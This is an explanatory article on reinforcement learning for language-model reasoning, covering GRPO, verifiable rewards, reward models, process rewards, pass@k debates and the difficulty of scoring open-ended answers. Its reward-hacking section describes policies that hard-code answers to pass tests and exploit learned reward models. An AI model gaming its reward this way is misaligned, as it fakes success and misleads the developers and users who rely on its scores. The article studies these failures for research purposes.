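# Reinforcement learning for open-ended reasoning, and rewards for the reasoning process

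## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour with a number, called the reward, and changing the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, apply reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. A pretrained model could give many different replies to a question, and reinforcement learning changes how likely the model is to give each one. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning heavily to improve reasoning, which here means the text a model writes before its answer, also called its chain of thought.

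The method has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Most questions that people care about are open-ended, meaning that they have many acceptable answers, which no simple program can grade. Examples include whether a patient should have an operation and which experiment a laboratory should run next. Much of the difficulty in extending the method to open-ended tasks lies in the reward.

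### One training step

The language model under training is the policy. In mathematical terms a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Because the rule gives probabilities, the same prompt can produce a different response each time. Training looks for the parameters that make the average reward as high as possible:

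$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

*DeepSeek-R1*, by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2025), describes one well-known run in detail. At each step, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of 512. Each response consisted of a chain of thought followed by an answer. A program then scored the responses. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that the program could find it and compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, the program ran the model's code against prepared tests. Responses also earned an equally weighted reward for keeping the reasoning between designated tags, but the reward did not depend on what the reasoning said. The algorithm then adjusted the model's parameters to make the better-scoring responses more probable.

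After 10,400 such steps, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. (These scores are for single attempts, or pass@1; pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.) Its responses had also grown much longer, and it checked its work and changed approach more often, although DeepSeek had given it no worked examples to imitate before this training. However, DeepSeek-AI also reports that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model may well have already had the habits that reinforcement learning strengthened.

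### From scores to an update

DeepSeek's algorithm for turning scores into an update is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which its researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares the responses to one prompt with each other. If the policy writes $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

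$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If only the first of four responses is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The right response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token (a word or a piece of a word) in a response has the same advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set ratio at once.

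Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, trains a second network to predict the reward and uses that prediction as its point of comparison. This network is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

If all four responses are wrong, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from this prompt. The same happens if all four are correct and the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1. The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so implementations typically add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

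A reward has to give different scores to better and worse responses to the same prompt. With a right-or-wrong check, this requires problems that the model currently solves only some of the time. On open-ended tasks, it requires a scorer that can detect differences in quality. A scorer that gives every competent essay 8 out of 10 may be fair, but those identical scores contribute nothing to training.

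Dividing by the standard deviation creates another problem. Rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. This is useful if the extra 0.01 reflects real quality, but if it is scoring noise, the update moves the policy in an arbitrary direction as strongly as a gap of 1 would. A program that outputs only 0 or 1 cannot produce such near-ties, but a model that grades on a fine scale can produce them often.

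Most versions of the algorithm also include a KL penalty, which subtracts more from the objective the further the policy's probabilities move from those of a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the policy. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. *Tulu 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) reports that when researchers lowered β, the model drifted further from its starting point and typically scored worse on average across their benchmarks.

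### Checking an answer and predicting a preference

The same Allen Institute project gave a name to training with a checkable reward: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In its simplest form the reward compares a response $y$ with a reference answer $y^*$:

$$R(y, y^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches } y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward of 1 is a convention, and *Tulu 3* used 10. Its roughly 30,000 training prompts came from two collections of mathematics problems and a set of instructions with constraints that a program can test, such as a minimum length. RLVR can therefore be used somewhat beyond mathematics and code. It needs a verifier, which decides during training whether a response passes, and here the verifier is a short program.

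The main alternative is a reward model, a model that has learned to score responses, usually from human preferences. People see two responses to one prompt and choose the better. The reward model $r$ then learns to give the preferred response the higher score, under the assumption that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

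Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This formula is known in statistics as the Bradley–Terry model. After training, the reward model can score any response to any prompt, including a poem or a letter of condolence, without a reference answer. But the score is a prediction of what people would prefer, and it can be wrong in systematic ways. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents RLVR as an attempt to avoid this weakness by replacing the reward model with a verification function.

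Some direct evidence suggests that replacing a learned reward model with a verification function helps where it is possible. The Allen Institute researchers found that, on grade-school mathematics, the verifiable reward worked better alone than with a reward model's scores added. DeepSeek used no learned reward models in its reasoning training, explaining that policies learn to exploit them in long runs and that retraining them is expensive. This evidence does not help with tasks for which nobody can write a verification function. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes that exact reference answers for such tasks may be missing or insufficient, so the reward has to come from the prompt and the response themselves.

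### Rewarding the answer or the reasoning

The rewards so far apply to the final answer, or to the response as a whole. A reward for the final answer alone is an outcome reward. A process reward scores the reasoning that leads to the answer, either step by step or as a whole. The two can disagree. Suppose a prompt asks what fraction of a club's 64 members are juniors, if there are 16 juniors, and the model responds:

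1. The fraction is 16/64.
2. Striking out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom leaves 1/4.
3. So one quarter of the members are juniors.

The answer is right, but the second step is invalid. Striking out the 2s in 12/24 also leaves 1/4, when the correct value is 1/2. An outcome reward gives this response 1. Under GRPO, if the other three responses in the group were wrong, every token in this one gets an advantage of +1.73, and the model becomes more likely to strike out digits in future. A process reward would give the first step 1 and the second step 0.

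The third step's label is a matter of convention. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked human annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution and counted everything from that point on as incorrect, which would make the labels here 1, 0, 0. A scheme that judges each step separately might well use 1, 0, 1.

The same researchers measured how often right answers rest on bad reasoning. Their trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems in which the model's reasoning contains at least one mistake. They list a rate of 14% for the best earlier system on grade-school word problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes false positives, solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, as the main weakness of checking only final answers. It adds that its own mathematics dataset probably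 exaggerates the problem.

GRPO can use either kind of reward. In the process version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, a process reward model scores each step of every response in the group. The algorithm normalizes these scores together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and the later ones. A low score for the digit-striking step would then lower the advantage of its tokens, even though the answer was right. This method requires someone or something to judge the steps. Uesato and colleagues had no reliable program for this, so human annotators produced their training set of 9,856 step labels, covering 1,560 solutions.

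### Reward hacking

Training will raise the reward by any method the policy finds. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. For example, suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists of numbers, and the reward is 1 if the program passes three tests. The policy may earn that reward with a program that cannot sort but checks for the three test lists and prints a stored result for each.

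*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states formally that with a reward of 0 or 1, the training objective depends only on how often the verifier accepts a response, whether or not the response is correct. A policy that is right 60% of the time and never hacks has the same objective value as one that is right 10% of the time and gets a hack accepted another 50%. This is a reason to doubt the claim in *Soft-SVeRL* that rewards from deterministic checkers, including unit tests, are "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy", since they are reliable only to the extent that the tests cover the task.

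Learned reward models give a policy more opportunities to exploit the reward. When DeepSeek trained a policy against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. In the second reinforcement learning stage of its final model, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked this kind of exploitation.

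### From preferences to reasoning

Reward models came first. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned using human comparisons between outputs as the source of reward. The resulting models followed instructions more reliably, and training on human preferences became a standard part of making an assistant.

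The turn to reasoning became public on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, against 12% for GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time. There was an early sign that the gains were uneven, because human raters preferred o1-preview, an early version, to GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some writing and language tasks.

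OpenAI published little about its method, but DeepSeek released its models and a detailed account in January 2025. Its results were uneven in the same way. R1-Zero was strong at mathematics but weak at writing and general questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. The full DeepSeek-R1 added human-style examples and, for general prompts, reward models. In the last stage of training, scores on mathematics and code changed fairly little, while the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user preference, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. *DeepSeek-R1* states that a dependable reward for writing is hard to construct. For tasks without one, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

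Much of the work since then has gone into finding rewards for such tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these attempts, including learned reward models, language models that act as judges, and rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for grading a response. Other methods base the reward on the policy's own certainty or on agreement among its sampled answers. Yang and colleagues regard the scores of reward models and judges as proxies for the real objective, and warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

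## What training on mathematics and code achieves, and where it stops

By September 2026, frontier systems were scoring close to the maximum on the hardest standard mathematics tests. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that month that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and that Epoch AI, which maintains the set, had declared it saturated. Although mathematics scores have risen, researchers still disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes its existing ones more reliable, and about whether the gains extend to other kinds of work. Most of the evidence comes from fairly small open models, because outside researchers can train them and compare them before and after training.

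### Reliability and coverage

Researchers usually test for new ability by comparing pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, at small and large $k$. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of them 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, so a user who asks once is nine times as likely to get a right answer. But with 100 attempts per problem, the base model scores $1-0.95^{100}$, or about 99%, and the trained model scores 50%. The base model scores higher whenever each problem gets 14 or more attempts.

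Drawing exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With four attempts and one success, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

The measure reflects reliability at small k and coverage at large k, where coverage means which problems the model can solve at all. Coverage is most useful where a program can pick out the right answer. A proof checker can find one valid proof among 256 attempts, but a patient with 256 treatment plans has no such tool for finding the good one. For open-ended tasks, a gain in reliability may therefore be worth more than a gain in coverage.

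### Coverage before and after training

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from grade-school problems to AIME. They gave the base and trained models the same prompt, without worked examples, and drew up to 1,024 responses per problem. They also tested programming models and a model that solves mathematics problems that include pictures.

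The trained models won at small k, and the base models caught up and then overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues then ran their own training, so that they could follow one model over time. These are the scores, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B under GRPO on competition problems:

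| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, held-out problems | pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement on held-out problems and reduced coverage only slightly. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the held-out ones, where pass@256 fell by more than 4. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from training too long on the same 2,000 problems. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms on the held-out problems, three of them (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) matched or slightly exceeded the base model at pass@256, so a loss of coverage isn't inevitable.

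Yue and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base model and cannot go beyond it. On the 2024 AIME, the base 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, however, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed. Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. The base model assigned the trained model's responses about the same probability as its own more typical ones, but this test covered only two problems.

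GRPO's arithmetic offers one reason for the pattern, since a problem contributes only when its group of responses contains both a success and a failure. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the probability of this for $G$ independent responses:

$$q_G(p) = 1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

With eight responses per prompt, the probability is about 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, 8% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts, and 0.8% for one it solves once in a thousand. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it can already solve fairly often. As training makes the approaches that work on those problems more likely, the model can lose its rare solutions to other problems.

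In distillation, a model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, so it doesn't have to find a solution itself first. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k they tested. They take this as evidence that a stronger model can supply reasoning that RLVR alone did not produce.

### Can training extend what a model can solve?

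One objection is that base models may get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the answer to any given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and concludes that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues had tried to rule out luck by reading the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved. They found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. For AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Their programming results showed the same crossing curves, and a program is very unlikely to pass a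 full set of tests by luck. Guessing probably inflates the base models' AIME scores at k = 1,024, but it doesn't explain the whole effect.

Another objection is that losses on some problems can mask gains on others in the total score. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. But the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so total pass@256 did not show the gain. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, total pass@256 rose above the base model's. Updates on problems with higher success rates could lower it.

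Counts of newly solved problems need care, because 256 failures do not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. It then has about a 40% chance of solving the problem in another 256 attempts, even if the model has not changed. A fair count would also resample the base model. The rise in total pass@256 is better evidence, because it does not depend on selecting problems that the base model failed before.

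Making each step more reliable may also be enough to let a model solve new problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the solution about once in 27,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it succeeds about once in eight. Training that only "sharpens" steps the model already knows can therefore look like new ability, because the model now solves a problem that it would probably have failed before, even with thousands of attempts.

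The training method also matters. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence that longer and carefully controlled training can extend a model's coverage. Their own curriculum has three rounds. In each round, they sampled up to 256 solutions per problem to find problems at the edge of the model's reach, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20–43 of them, and then ran GRPO. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

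The teacher's solutions brought in reasoning from outside, much as distillation does, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues' Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of the 2024 AIME and 12.2% of the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts. In *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base solved 33.3% of the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 within only 32 attempts. Part of the curriculum's gain may therefore come from fixing problems caused by a poor test set-up, such as unfinished or badly formatted answers. The average for ordinary RLVR also combines very different results across models. Pass@256 rose on all three benchmarks for Qwen3-8B and fell on all three for Llama 3.1.

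Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, also found that RLVR can make existing successes more reliable while losing other correct solutions. In some of their models, word choices became more varied on average while the final answers became more alike, so varied text does not guarantee varied solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes the strictest position, arguing that without outside exploration RLVR can only exploit, preserve or destroy what the base model already contains.

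Ordinary RLVR seems mainly to raise the probability of solutions that the base model could already produce. The claim that it can never do more than this is much weaker, given the gains from concentrating on hard problems and the argument about longer solutions. It is unclear how far this applies to frontier systems. Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters, and they suggest that training might behave differently at larger scale or when a model acts over many turns and sees the results.

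### Gains from random rewards

A rise in pass@1 does not prove that the model learned from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute that followed, reports that random rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. The effect largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. Llama and OLMo 2 models, from other developers, improved little or got worse.

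This is strange, because a random reward is as likely to make a response less probable as more probable, and these effects should cancel out over many steps. One explanation is that GRPO's clipping rule affects tokens unequally and ends up favouring what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which works well on this benchmark.

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because the training and test parts of the dataset are similar. The paper argues that, with clipping,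 random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its choices.

*Checking the Checkers* also describes a third view, on which the clipping effect is too small to matter and the strength of the starting model decides the outcome. Some researchers have found that random rewards also improve models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested OLMo 2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with prompts made of random tokens. The result depended sharply on whether the tokens were accompanied by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. On this account, the instruction draws out useful behaviour that the model already has, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

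Researchers used different prompts, clipping rules and models, so the cause remains open. Even so, anyone testing a new reward on a Qwen model and an old mathematics benchmark needs to compare it with a random reward, since almost any training might have produced the same gain.

### Transfer to other questions with fixed answers

If RLVR mostly strengthens what a model can already do, training on mathematics might still help elsewhere, for example by making a model work more carefully. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open models that did well in mathematics. They sorted other tests into two groups: "other reasoning", such as science questions, coding and planning, and "non-reasoning", such as conversation about a passage and following instructions. Their Transferability Index divides a model's average relative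 gain in a group, $\Delta R$, by its average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{non}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

A positive value means that performance outside mathematics improved too. Many of the models had negative values. The training method predicted the result better than model size or architecture did. Models trained by reinforcement learning generally kept or improved their other abilities, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given solutions, often lost some of them.

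Since these models differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base by both methods on the same mathematics problems. For fine-tuning, they used solutions from a larger Qwen model, and for reinforcement learning only the correct answers. The reinforcement-learning version rose from 27.7% to 53.8% on average in mathematics and from 45.7% to 53.2% on non-reasoning tests. The better of the two fine-tuned versions in mathematics reached 49.8% there but fell to 21.1% on the non-reasoning tests. On other reasoning, the average of the four published scores went from 30.2% to 51.0% with reinforcement learning and to 45.3% with fine-tuning. (The paper prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning, which does not match its own scores.)

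The index makes the transfer look broader than it was. The reinforcement-learning version has an index of +29.3 for non-reasoning tests, but nearly nine-tenths of that comes from one benchmark, CoQA, where the base model scored 10.0% and the trained model 28.2%. Its score for following instructions rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%. Most of its relative gain in other reasoning comes from a planning benchmark where the base model scored 10.7%. Such a low starting score may mean that the base model could not present an answer properly. The evidence that reinforcement learning does less damage than imitation is stronger than the evidence that training on mathematics teaches general reasoning.

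Huan and colleagues offer a plausible reason why reinforcement learning does less damage than fine-tuning. The policy learns from its own responses, so its word probabilities stay closer to the base model's. On mathematics problems, they found that the words whose probabilities shifted most after reinforcement learning were connectives such as "But" and "So", while fine-tuning shifted a wider mix that included many irrelevant words.

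Imitation can also improve reasoning outside mathematics. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five ways of teaching mathematics. Fine-tuning on short solutions often made models worse at other reasoning, while fine-tuning on long solutions in which the writer checks and corrects the work made them better. LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on only 817 such long solutions, improved by a relative 10.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.8% on LogiQA, a logic test. Its responses also became longer outside mathematics. Zhou and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems improved general reasoning too. Their results are consistent with Huan and colleagues' if the models mainly carry over a habit of working at length, which helps on a logic puzzle but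 may not help in a short conversation.

The habit seems to help less where an answer depends on knowledge. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that training on code improved programming by 9.5% and mathematics by 15.4% on average, and that training on mathematics also helped with code. But scores on knowledge-intensive tasks fell by 0.27% for models trained on mathematics, code or both. Training on knowledge-intensive reasoning did improve mathematics and code. Similarly, Huan and colleagues' reinforcement-learning model gained only 2.6 points on HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions.

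### Transfer to open-ended conversation

Most of these tests still have one right answer for each question. Yin and colleagues studied transfer between such questions and open-ended conversation, varying the prompts and the reward separately. Earlier comparisons had usually changed both together, so nobody could tell which mattered.

Each training run started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used 5,000 prompts, the same PPO algorithm and 60 rounds of training. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions in many subjects with reference answers, or ordinary chat requests. The verifier compared the final answer with the reference, using a program for mathematics and a small language model for web questions. The alternative to the verifier was a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which was not given the reference answers.

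They tested mathematics on MATH500 and AIME, programming on HumanEval, and conversation on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In the two conversation tests, a language model judges each response against one from an older version of GPT-4. The scores below are percentages, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are corrected for response length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
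|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
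| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of prompts and reward made little difference to performance in mathematics and programming. The model trained on chat scored 79.2% on MATH500, and the one trained with RLVR on mathematics scored 79.8%, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. This 0.6-point difference is well within the noise, because the MATH500 score changed by 2.0 points when Yin and colleagues repeated one configuration with a different random seed. RLVR may have a small advantage on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3% on AIME against 11.7% for training on chat.

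In conversation, the reward and the prompts both mattered, and the effect of each depended on the other. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the prompts were mathematics problems and 12.7 when they were web questions. Responses to a competition problem differ little in quality apart from the answer itself, so a reward model has less to judge. More data did not help with the verifier. An existing model trained with the same verifier on 46 times as many web questions scored 30.3, while the model trained with the reward model on chat prompts scored 61.2.

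The two kinds of training can also run one after the other. RLVR on mathematics, followed by training on chat with the reward model, gave the best MATH500 score, 83.2%. The resulting model scored 80.3% on Arena-Hard but only 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2.

The conversation scores depend heavily on the judge. Replacing the original judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, with Gemini 3.8 Flash lowered the AlpacaEval 2 scores from 61.2 to 21.9 for chat training and from 29.9 to 8.9 for RLVR on mathematics. Chat training still scored higher, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13. Chat training also produced longer responses, with a median of 729 tokens against roughly 440 for the verifier runs, but it still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. The chat policy was trained with a model of human preferences and evaluated by another model, so any preferences the two models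 share would raise its score. No people rated these responses, and neither benchmark tests whether medical advice is safe or a legal argument is sound, so higher conversation scores do not necessarily mean better open-ended reasoning.

### Transfer, or abilities the model already had?

The base model had probably learned the mathematics tested by MATH500 in pretraining, and almost any sensible training may have helped it use that knowledge, so the MATH500 result doesn't prove that learning to chat teaches mathematics. Several details in Yin and colleagues' results suggest this explanation. A run with only 1,000 chat prompts raised MATH500 from 71.6% to 76.4%, and five times as many prompts, with four times as many rounds of training, added less than 3 points. AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.8 to 61.2 over the same range.

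The pass@k results are consistent with this. Across three years of AIME, RLVR on mathematics nearly doubled pass@1, from 7.7% to 14.3%, but pass@32 was 33.3% for the base model and 38.9% for the trained one. On the 2026 exam alone, the base model scored higher at 32 attempts, although the exam has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Thirty-two attempts are also too few to determine how the two models would compare with many more.

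Yin and colleagues argue that training improved the reasoning itself, because reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of responses to about 20%, while badly formatted answers were rare from the start. However, they counted degenerate output, such as endlessly repeated text or a bare restatement of the problem, as a reasoning error, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to stay on task. The same could be true of conversation, where RLVR on mathematics raised the Arena-Hard score from 26.5% to 64.2%. About a quarter of the base model's responses on that benchmark hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after training.

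The verifier helped much less when the model had already been trained to follow instructions. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one such model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. RLVR on mathematics raised MATH500 from 43.6% to 46.8% and Arena-Hard from 26.0% to 27.2%. Training with the reward model on chat prompts still raised Arena-Hard to 45.9%. This model had little untapped conversational ability for the verifier to bring out, and further improvement required a reward that distinguished better replies from worse ones.

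The experiment lacks a control run with random rewards. If training on chat prompts with random scores also brought Qwen3-4B-Base close to 79% on MATH500, the reward model would not explain the improvement in mathematics. Otherwise, its scores would have to contain some information about sound reasoning, which Yin and colleagues suggest is possible for a strong preference model.

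## Why open-ended answers are hard to score

Most advice, analysis and writing has no reference answer, so its score must come from a person's judgement or from a model that imitates that judgement. Such judgement is hard to get for several reasons, and a method that removes one obstacle may leave the others.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Many tasks have more than one good answer. If a user asks for a web page that tracks household spending, two programmers could write equally good pages with different code, layouts and buttons. Scoring a response by its similarity to a reference page would penalize good work for being different. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to build such applications, specifying what each page had to do but leaving the implementation open.

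Quality also has several parts, which can conflict. A legal memo that covers every risk is longer and harder to use than one that covers the main two. Combining these qualities into a single reward requires deciding how much weight to give each, and that decision can change which response scores highest. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on professional questions in law and finance. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed instructions remarkably well but was not among the top four models overall, so giving more weight to following instructions would have favoured it.

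Even experts who apply the same standard reach different verdicts. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that repeating the review would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers.

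For some tasks, nobody can know the result for months or years. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but would take years to test for whether it benefits people in general.

Other answers make factual claims that the grader cannot check. Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. A model that grades the essay without access to its sources can only judge whether the statements sound right.

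Finally, judging responses takes time and money. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero required scoring about 5.3 million responses. A physician who spent five minutes on each would need about 440,000 hours, or more than 200 years of full-time work.

### From exact answers to matters of taste

Most tasks lie somewhere between a sum and a poem, and a program can check part of the work:

| Task | What a program can check | What still needs judgement |
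|---|---|---|
| Solve an equation | The final answer | The reasoning, if it matters |
| Write a sorting program | Its output on prepared tests | Cases the tests miss, and readability |
| Build a web application | Whether the code is valid and runs | Whether it does what the user wanted |
| Write a report with citations | Whether each source exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the sources support the claims, and whether they are the right sources |
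| Advise a patient about surgery | Little beyond doses and dates | Almost everything |
| Write a poem | Its length and form | Whether it is any good |

Jin and colleagues used this mixture in their reward. An application with an invalid format or faulty code gets 0, and one that would fail when it runs gets 0.1. Any other application gets more than 0.2 and at most 1, depending on how well it meets the listed requirements. A page that works badly therefore scores higher than one that doesn't work. The trained model passed 41.25% of the tests on one benchmark of interactive applications, 14.4 points more than before reinforcement learning. However, the environment inferred the page's behaviour from its source code, so even the scores for partly checkable requirements depended on a model's interpretation of the code.

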